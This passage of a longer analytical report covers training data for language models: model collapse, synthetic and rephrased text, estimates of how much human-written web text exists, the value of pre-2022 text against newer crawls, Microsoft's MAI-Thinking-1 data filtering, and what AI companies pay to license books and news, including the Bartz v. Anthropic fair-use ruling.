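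No developer could meet that ratio, but it isn't a requirement. Marchi and colleagues prove that enough human data guarantees stability, but they don't prove that a smaller amount leads to collapse. Their more useful finding is that earlier work underestimated how much human data is necessary, because it measured distance in a way that hardly registers rare outputs.

Developers also train on text from each other's models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Errors stay under control if every model has a path back to a reliable source, which can be human text or a fixed model trained on it. The path can be indirect, so a model can do well without seeing any human text. However, a model that learns only from its own output can degrade others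 that learn from it, even if they also have a reliable source.

### Text swept up by accident and text made on purpose

A developer who finds AI-written text in a crawl usually doesn't know which model wrote it, what the prompt was or whether anyone checked the result. Even removing the output of a company's own models doesn't always work, as Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) show in *Language Generation with Replay*. They imagine a program that learns a language from examples, while an adversary adds some of the program's own earlier output, mistakes included. The program could ignore every sentence it has produced before, but people may write some of those sentences too, so it would also ignore real evidence. They prove that in some settings the program can still learn as well as it could without the added output, while in others a task that was possible becomes impossible.

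Synthetic data, which developers generate for training, avoids much of this uncertainty. The developer chooses the prompts, knows which model answered them and can discard the failures. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews several ways to filter the data, such as keeping only the samples that a separate model scores highest, or using human feedback, which pushes later models toward what the human judges prefer.

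Checks on generated text work because they add information that the generating model didn't have. If a developer runs a generated program and keeps it only if it gives the right answer, the next model learns from the test as well as from the last model. A filter that prefers typical-looking text doesn't add this information, and it would probably make rare material disappear faster. Checking facts and reasoning also won't catch everything, since models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

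Another method is to rewrite human text. For *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model restate noisy web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or questions and answers. A model trained on both the originals and the rewrites reached the same quality about three times as fast as one trained only on the originals.

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for a much larger comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Model-generated textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results in many subjects, especially when there was little of it.

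Rewrites and textbooks plausibly differ because a rewritten page keeps the facts from the human original and changes only the wording, while a model generating a textbook has to supply the facts itself and will leave out any it has forgotten. These experiments cover only one round of generation, so they don't rule out slow damage over many rounds. But they do show that a training set can be better when one-third of it is machine-written, which conflicts with the idea that AI text always makes a training set worse. The results also make human text more valuable, because every rewrite needs an original.

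### Keep the old text, but don't refuse the new

In nearly every experiment and proof where models do not degrade, the developer keeps some original data or has a steady supply of new human data. Keeping the original data is far cheaper than obtaining new data. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a collapsed model can hardly ever recover. That may be true of a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer who still has the original text can train another model on it.

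The case for refusing all text from after 2022 is much weaker. *Strong model collapse* comes closest to supporting such a ban, but a developer who stopped at 2022 would create a new mismatch between the training data and present-day language and events. Turgeman and Tirer's result is that a mostly human-written crawl still improves a model at the normal rate. They also point out that generative models have kept improving dramatically while training on uncurated data. That rules out a rapid general collapse so far, but it doesn't show that the AI text was harmless, because nobody knows how much better those models would be without it.

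Shumailov and colleagues warned that training new models may become increasingly difficult without crawls from before the mass adoption of AI "or direct access to data generated by humans at scale". People who cite this warning for the value of pre-2022 text tend to leave out the part about direct access. A company with hundreds of millions of users, or the money to pay writers, may have that access even without the older crawls.

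Smaller developers are probably more exposed to this risk. They often depend on whatever text they can download, including the output of other companies' models, and have little human writing of their own.

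## Is human-written text running out?

In June 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the public web held the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text. It forecast that AI developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. 2026 is nearly over, and developers don't appear to have reached the limit, though some may be getting close.

The 300 trillion figure is an effective stock, the amount of text after adjusting for quality and the value of repeated use. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

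### How Epoch AI counted the web

The method comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), a paper they rewrote for the 2024 estimate. Nobody has a list of all web pages, so they estimated the size of Google's index. They picked 100 words, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word is on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google finds it on 2.5 billion, the index has about 250 billion pages. That was also their median across the 100 words, with an interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

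250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which takes account of the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion.

Most of that is poor training material. From earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, once they have removed duplicates, without making models much worse. They can also train on the same text more than once, which Epoch AI treats as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. Middle values for both adjustments give roughly the published figure:

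510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion

So the stock is really about 100 trillion different tokens, each used a few times.

These adjustments matter more than the page count. In the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers counted about 10 trillion high-quality tokens and predicted that developers would use them up by 2024. They had assumed that books, papers and similar collections made up about half of good training data. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can do better than such collections, and that repeating data during training does little harm. The forecast moved by four years because researchers changed their minds about which text is usable, and that could happen again.

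On the demand side, the largest training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year and contained around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate they reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with the median forecast of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on computing power. A training run takes about 6 arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For a given amount of computing, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. With C operations, the ideal number of tokens is therefore

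D = √(20 × C / 6)

Companies often use more text than this, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 times the ideal ratio. Exceeding the ratio by a factor of k takes √k times as much text for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they exceeded the ratio fivefold, and by 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

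### How the forecast looks in December 2026

If the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, they would have about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. That is above the trend for 2025 but far below 300 trillion.

The companies with the strongest models don't publish such numbers, but there is indirect evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need about 18 trillion tokens by the formula above. With the same number of operations, a model that exceeds the ideal ratio tenfold would need 58 trillion, and one that exceeds it a hundredfold would need 183 trillion,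 or about 60 percent of Epoch AI's stock.

This is only a rough guide. The ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, which many current models don't, and other companies may use far more computing than Anthropic. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models exceed the ideal ratio by up to a hundredfold. They also mention "hundreds of trillions of tokens of pretraining data", without a source. If that is right, the token counts of the largest training runs already fall within Epoch AI's interval for the whole stock, although those counts would include repeated and synthetic text.

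### How much of it predates 2022

Epoch AI's estimate includes text from any year up to 2024. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the web's text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. At those rates, at least 400 trillion of the 510 trillion unfiltered tokens would already have been online at the end of 2021. But 2 to 16 percent of links break each year, and pages that have disappeared are useful only if somebody saved a copy.

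RedPajama-V2, a public collection that Together AI released in 2023, gives an idea of how much people did save. It draws on 84 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which reuses part of the collection, gives its size as over 100 billion documents, of which 20 billion remain after duplicates are removed. Together AI put the version without duplicates at 30 trillion tokens. (*RedPajama* (2024) gives a total of more than 100 trillion tokens, but that includes many copies of the same pages.) The newest snapshot is from spring 2023, and roughly a tenth of the snapshots date from 2022 or later. If every snapshot contributed equally, about 27 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens would come from pages captured before 2022.

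That is three quarters of the Qwen3 training set. With Epoch AI's allowance for repetition, it equals about 80 trillion tokens, or roughly a quarter of the estimated effective stock. A developer would want to filter it further, since it still has many near-duplicates and much weak writing, but it also covers only five European languages and leaves out most books. As a rough estimate, anyone can download enough pre-2022 web text for most of one large training run, but the complete web of 2021 was several times larger.

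### Email and private messages

People write far more in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social networks and other closed platforms hold about 760 trillion tokens, though they consider this accurate only to within a factor of ten. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. The researchers convert this to 165 trillion tokens a year, but they seem to multiply by 0.8 words per token when they should divide, which would give about 260 trillion.

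For email, they start from 300 billion messages received a day and assume that one in ten is unique and has 50 words. This gives 625 trillion tokens a year, more than the whole indexed web. They compare this figure with the total stock on closed platforms, but it covers only one year of email. Email from the decade before 2022 could add up to thousands of trillions of tokens. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and if only one email in a hundred is unique, the total is ten times smaller.

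Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of this text. Training on it would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies each hold a part of it. It also wouldn't last long, because if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only about ten months.

### Getting more out of the same text

The cheapest way to stretch a fixed collection is to train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models on different amounts of repeated text and fitted a formula to the results:

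D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, and later ones add less and less.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
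| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| No limit | 16.4 × U |

Four passes are therefore about 93 percent as good as four times as much text. The lower rows of the table are less reliable, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that after too many passes a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, and left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

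Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from just 200 million tokens with unlimited computing. To reduce memorization, they used weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step, and found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, bigger models kept getting better, and the trend suggested that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43. They then trained several small models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined this way, had a loss below 3.43.

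They estimate that a developer using both methods could match the best result of ordinary training with 5.17 times less data. They extrapolated that figure to infinitely many models of infinite size, so no trained model has achieved it. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight averaged ones, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit. When they continued training existing models on mathematical text, 4 billion tokens used this way did better than 73 billion used normally.

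Hiding random words during training gives a further gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens masked, which makes it harder for the models to rely on memorized passages. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a lack of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the standard formulas for planning training runs don't account for. Bigger models are therefore a less promising way to make up for missing text.

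These experiments used a few hundred million tokens, around 100,000 times fewer than a large company uses. Kim and colleagues' trend lines suggest that the savings persist with more data, but a 5.17-fold saving remains unproven at full scale, and the evidence for modest repetition is much stronger.

Developers can also choose their text better. Patel and Han took one public model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different pairings of the two. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, Epoch AI was too strict in keeping only 10 to 40 percent of the web, and the stock of usable text is larger than it estimated.

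### Has a lack of text slowed progress?

If developers were short of useful text, we would expect their models' predictions to stop improving. Outsiders could only guess whether that had happened until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They show the average penalty L on held-out text, which OpenAI had kept out of training, for base models going back to GPT-3.5.

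Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for the evaluation group METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

A fixed supply of human text can't have been the only obstacle during the slow period, because the web did not suddenly grow in early 2026. The period does look like what a shortage of text would produce. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for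 two years, then applied two years of research at about the same time as it began larger training runs. That fits the timing, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

These measurements are limited evidence about human writing because OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase. They show how well models predict code, which is easier to generate and check than prose. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that some gains may come from deciding how much code to include in the training mix. A larger share of code would presumably lower the measured loss without making the model better at prose. The test set is also small, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

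Models also improve in ways that the loss doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. This stage needs tasks with checkable answers more than large amounts of human prose.

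Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource". This roughly matches the prediction by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would get around the shortage through more efficient training, synthetic data and other kinds of data. The 2026 record is good evidence that scarcity hasn't stopped progress. But it is weak evidence that human text is still plentiful, because neither Kaplan nor Pachocki says how much of it went into the models. OpenAI could already have used all the public text it considers worth having.

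### Languages with less text

Some languages have far less text than the global total suggests. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese experts increasingly warn of a shortage of good training text in their language. According to figures Stan cites from the web survey firm W3Techs, Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese.

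If Chinese text makes up 1.3 percent of the indexed web, it comes to about 6.6 trillion tokens before filtering and 1.3 trillion after, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the web's size. The Qwen3 training set is more than five times the unfiltered total, so if the 1.3 percent figure is right, Alibaba must have relied mostly on other languages and synthetic text. A model can learn chemistry from English pages and explain it in Chinese, but English pages contain little about a local Chinese court or how people in Chengdu joke.

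The 1.3 percent figure probably understates how much text is written in Chinese. W3Techs counts websites, not words, and such counts vary widely. The estimates that Villalobos and colleagues collected for English range from 20 to 59 percent of the web. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers, Stan reports, and publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. The shortage of Chinese text is therefore partly a problem of access. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028. The plan covers fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance, so it may add little everyday prose.

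Smaller languages have much less text to begin with. A language with 0.01 percent of the web would have around 50 billion tokens, or 10 billion after filtering. Old snapshots are probably worth more to its speakers than to English speakers, because AI-text detectors work poorly outside English, which makes it hard for developers to remove AI-generated text from new crawls.

Paying people to write is also more realistic for a small language. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They reasonably dismiss this as a way to expand the world's supply. But at the same pace, about 1,100 people could double the filtered stock of the small language in a year. Real writers are much slower, perhaps by a factor of ten, but even then a government could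 afford the project.

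## Is text from before 2022 better training material than newer text?

For most purposes, text from before 2022 is no better for training than carefully filtered newer text. In 2026, Microsoft trained a strong model on text it had collected as late as March of that year. Old text also loses value as language changes and new events occur. In one experiment, Reddit posts lost half their training value after seven or eight years. The rate depends on the subject, and writing about history loses hardly any value.

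### A strong model trained on recent text

For MAI-Thinking-1, released on June 2, 2026, Microsoft tried to keep AI-written text out of pretraining without going back to old snapshots. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens with no synthetic data. Collection ended in June 2025 for public code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs, and March 2026 for books and journals.

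Most of the web pages came from Microsoft's own crawler. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), that crawl ran from February 2024 to December 2025, so Microsoft captured all of these pages after ChatGPT's release, although people must have written many of them earlier. The company then narrowed them down:

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawl pages and extract their text | 1.2 trillion |
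| Remove policy violations, adult content, blocked sites and overlap with PDFs | 794 billion |
| Drop domains with a lot of AI-written text | Not reported |
| Remove exact copies | 423 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 190 billion |
| Select English pages for general web text | 4.6 billion |

An AI-text detector scored individual pages and staff inspected sites by hand to find the domains to drop. In the last step, a quality model rejected the lowest-scoring 70 percent of English pages, and rules about punctuation, common phrases and similar features removed many more. Pages on science, mathematics and code were selected separately.

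Microsoft also used about 300 billion page captures from Common Crawl. When the same address had been captured several times, Microsoft kept only the latest version, so a 2025 capture replaced one from 2019. A developer who believed that older captures made better training material would have kept the earliest.

Like other large models, the company's model was trained on a crawl of the public web. The company calls its data "clean", which some readers took to mean that it had avoided unlicensed web text. Willison (2026) at first hoped so too, but corrected the post after reading the technical report.

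*Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives two reasons for avoiding other models' output. The first is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because a model that imitates another is tied to its teacher's design and adapts poorly to new situations. The second is that developers who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand or improve it. Neither reason depends on model collapse or on AI text lowering test scores, and both apply less to text that a company generates with its own models.

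Microsoft did use its own models to generate such text for the later stages of training. They wrote worked solutions in mathematics, science and software engineering, and the answers for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns from examples of good responses. Language models also helped choose the pretraining text, where they could keep or delete passages but not add any.

### How good is the model?

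Microsoft AI compared its pretrained model with others on held-out text using bits per byte, where lower is better. This measure expresses the prediction penalty L per byte of text instead of per token, so that models with different tokens can be compared.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Code | Questions and answers | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.259 | 0.463 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
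| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| Microsoft's model | 35 billion | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 0.240 | 0.434 | 0.394 | 0.379 |

Microsoft's model beat the three others of similar size, though its lead over Kimi K2 in mathematics was only 0.2 percent. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it on all four tests. The code test came from Microsoft's own training software, which could favor a Microsoft model. After further training, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

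A developer can therefore train a strong model on recent text without synthetic pretraining data. It is unknown whether the AI-text filter contributed anything. The company's account of its data pipeline doesn't include the number of pages the filter removed or a comparison with a model trained without the filter. Microsoft measures what a data source contributes by training a model from scratch on a mixture in which that source makes up half. A run like this with the rejected domains would have provided some evidence of the filter's effect.

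The model probably learned from some AI-written text anyway. Dropping whole domains removes sites that publish mostly AI text, but leaves AI-written pages on mostly human-written sites. AI text has grown mostly on poorly connected sites, which suits this method, but Visokay and colleagues also found some on the most central sites. Code is a bigger gap in the filtering. It made up 54.6 percent of the training tokens, compared with 14.9 percent for general web text. Microsoft describes an AI-text detector for web pages but none for the code, which it collected until June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants.

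Microsoft could discard a great deal of text because it still had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text after all the filtering and used only 4.5 trillion. A developer with a smaller crawl can discard less, which matters for competition.

Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for an AI-text filter, because they mostly check the form of a text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that feed junk to AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps a crawler in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set that the company Hugging Face builds from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 maze pages, one of which was in FineWeb. That page included the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence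 of 0.985.

One bad page in 443 million is harmless, but the results for code were worse. About 94 percent of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain, passed the filters designed for the coding model StarCoder2, even though two-thirds of the code the researchers audited had defects. Microsoft AI uses similar filters and several other checks on public code.

### Comparing crawls from different years

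Training identical models on crawls from different years is a more direct way to find out whether the date matters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) built versions of C4, a filtered form of Common Crawl, with text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned each model on dated examples from five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years.

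Models scored an average of 0.41 points lower for each year between their pretraining text and the test. The loss was 0.59 and 0.73 points on the two news tasks and 0.23 on the science task. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove it. Text can also be too new, since the 2022 model did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama years. But scores fell more steeply when the test was newer than the training text.

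Even the newest of these crawls contained very little AI-written text, so the experiment measures almost only the effect of ageing. If the loss continued at the same rate, a model trained on text up to the end of 2021 would now lose about 2 points on average, and 3 to 4 points on news.

That effect is similar in size to those of other routine choices. In the same study, removing the lowest-quality 9 percent of C4 improved question answering by about 2.5 percent, and leaving books out of another collection made it about 2.7 percent worse. The comparison is rough because the tests and scales differ, but it suggests that the date of a text matters no more than its source and quality.

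Longpre and colleagues also found that newer crawls were more diverse and less toxic, but scored lower on an automatic measure of quality. Scores began falling before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the only reason if writing in a 2016 crawl looks better than writing in a 2025 crawl. The measure also gives higher scores to text that resembles edited sources such as Wikipedia and books, and it may have penalized emoji and casual writing.

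Pages that survive only in old snapshots may be worse than average. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face designed its filters by comparing two versions of a crawl from 2013. For the "high-quality" version, it removed duplicates only within that crawl. For the "low-quality" version, it removed duplicates across all the crawls, which left mainly text that the others lacked. Pages that kept reappearing were apparently better training material than pages that didn't. This is a reason to doubt that vanished pages are valuable in bulk, though a badly written page may still contain a fact that exists nowhere else.

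Small experiments like these can give results that don't hold for larger models. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, the date of the text made almost no difference to a model with 20 million parameters. Microsoft AI found that a training mixture heavy in science text was better for small models, but partway through a run of 20 trillion tokens, a code-heavy mixture overtook it even on science. The engineers suspect the cause was two repetitive sources that helped small models but gave a large one little further benefit. If AI-written text is repetitive in the same way, tests on small models may not show how much it harms large ones.

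### How quickly text loses value

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured the ageing of text as an equivalent loss in quantity. Developers can use this measure, unlike a drop in test scores, to work out how much more old text would make up for its age. They divided Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018 by date and trained a small model on each period. They tested every model on text from the other periods, then calculated how much text from the test period would have produced equally good predictions. If 100 megabytes of old text does as well as 80 megabytes of current text, it has kept 80 percent of its value.

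After about seven years, 100 megabytes was worth only 50 megabytes of current text. If value falls at a constant rate, with a half-life of h years, the share left after t years is

V = (1/2)^(t/h)

Text from the end of 2021 is now five years old. With a half-life of seven years, it has kept (1/2)^(5/7), or 61 percent, of its value.

Subjects differ widely from the average. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) fitted a separate rate to each of many Reddit forums. They estimated a half-life of 8.2 years for all of Reddit, which would leave 66 percent after five years. The last column of this table shows their rates applied to text from the end of 2021.

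| Reddit forum | Half-life in years | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| History | 169 | 98% |
| Relationships | 67 | 95% |
| Movies | 27 | 88% |
| Technology | 12.8 | 76% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 66% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 47% |
| World news | 3.0 | 31% |

The decline isn't always smooth. Political discussion from October 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, as the next presidential election approached.

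These percentages come from datasets of about 100 megabytes, and Valavi and colleagues warn that a simple half-life is not an adequate model because the loss also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a model has unlimited old text and learns its patterns perfectly. Its average penalty on current text is then

H(now) + KL(now ‖ old)

H is the unpredictability of current text, which no model can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for using old patterns to predict current text. More old text doesn't reduce this penalty, so a finite amount of current text can be better training data than any amount of old text. The disadvantage of old text grows with the size of the dataset.

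MAI-Thinking-1 trained on more than a million times as much text as these small models, so by this theory 61 percent could be much too high for a large developer. But the theory treats all text as one population. A large model can often infer from names, dates and topics that a page describes 2015, and can learn from it without predicting that 2026 will look the same. For the same reason, I don't expect old text to do much harm in a large mixture, although Valavi and colleagues show that adding it can make a simpler model less accurate.

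### Which text for which use?

New crawls contain more AI-written text, and old crawls are out of date. To compare these problems, suppose that pages with AI text are worthless and that a perfect filter removes them. Based on Visokay and colleagues' estimate, 76 of every 100 pages in an August 2026 crawl would remain. A hundred pages from the end of 2021 are worth between 61 and 66 current ones, so the new crawl is better. If only English pages are counted, 67 of every 100 would remain, which makes the two crawls nearly equal. The result also depends on the subject. A hundred old pages are worth 98 current ones for history, where old text is much better, but only 31 for world news, where it is much worse.

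This arithmetic is crude. Real filters make mistakes, and the AI text they miss may be useful or harmful rather than worthless. The arithmetic also leaves out the option of training on both older and newer text, which most developers have.

Newer text is necessary for current facts, since nothing from 2021 describes an election in 2024. Newer code is also necessary for work that depends on recent software, because a program written for a 2021 version of a library may fail on the current version. AI-written code is less of a worry than AI-written prose because it is easier to check.

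The case for old text is stronger when the aim is to learn how people write. The way people discuss relationships, for example, changes so slowly that a five-year-old collection is hardly out of date, and it contains almost no chatbot habits. Its advantage is that developers don't need to filter out AI-generated text, so they avoid the mistakes such a filter makes. Old text isn't necessarily more varied, since Longpre and colleagues found that diversity rose up to 2022.

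Heavy filtering can remove much of the variety in a web crawl. For a stricter version of FineWeb, Hugging Face trained a classifier to recognize educational pages and kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on this version scored 37 percent on a general-knowledge exam, up from 33 percent. But it predicted informal writing less well. Its perplexity rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on a sample of Reddit and from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English. An AI-text detector selects for different things, but it can also discard human writing. A developer can get that writing from a 2021 snapshot without using a detector.

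## What do AI companies pay for older human writing?

AI companies pay from a few dollars for a used book to several thousand dollars for a license to train on a book. They pay more for legal permission, a steady supply of new text, or the right to show the text to users. No deal with known terms sets a higher price because a text predates 2022.

### What the licenses cover

A license for AI use can include a publisher's back archive, a feed of new text, or the right to display excerpts in a chatbot's answers. Many deals bundle these, so it is hard to tell what the archive alone is worth. Most of the terms below come from the sellers' own filings and statements. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the prices for News Corp and *The New York Times*.

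| Seller and buyer | Date | Price | Term | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, with Google and others | January 2024 | $203 million in total | 2 to 3 years | Posts and comments, including new ones as they appear |
| Wiley, with an unnamed technology company | Year to April 2024 | $23 million | One-time payment | Academic and professional books already in print |
| Taylor & Francis, with Microsoft | May 2024 | Over $10 million, then yearly payments | To 2027 | Academic writing and data |
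| Stack Overflow, with OpenAI | May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Programming questions and answers through a live interface |
| News Corp, with OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | 5 years | Archive, new articles and display |
| HarperCollins, reportedly with Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book | 3 years | Selected older nonfiction, if the author agrees |
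| *The New York Times*, with Amazon | May 2025 | $20 to $25 million a year | Several years | Training, and display of summaries and excerpts |
| Wikimedia Enterprise, with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others | Announced January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fast, structured feeds of Wikipedia |

Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service from the foundation behind Wikipedia, pay for quick updates in a consistent format rather than for the text itself, which anyone may copy for free. Reddit's deals are partly similar, because free copies of its older posts had circulated among researchers for years, but those copies did not include later posts.

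The Wiley and HarperCollins deals come closest to putting a price on pre-2022 text because they covered older books. But HarperCollins offered a flat fee, half of it for the author, so a book from 2021 would earn the same as one from 1995.

### Project Panama

The best-documented purchases are Anthropic's, because three authors sued the company and the case made many of its records public. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic began with pirated books. Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books in early 2021 and at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror.

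Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licenses, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher.

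Turvey's team instead asked distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk. An internal document called this Project Panama and said, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this" (*The Washington Post*, quoted in Price, *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, 2026). Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and discarded the paper. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) mentions vendor proposals to digitize between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

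According to its internal documents, Anthropic wanted these books for "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". Alsup noted that the company could have trained its models without books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, or extra computing.

### What the judge allowed

In American law, fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and how the copying affects its market. Alsup applied this test separately to training, scanning and the pirated library.

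Alsup ruled that training was fair use because the models learned from the books to produce something different. The authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave users copies of their work, and Alsup wrote that it would have been a different case if they had.

Scanning was fair use on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and replaced it with a digital one that took less space and was searchable. Anthropic destroyed the printed copy and did not share the digital one, so the number of copies stayed the same. The pirated library was not fair use because Anthropic had taken books it could have bought and planned to keep them "forever", whether or not it trained on them.

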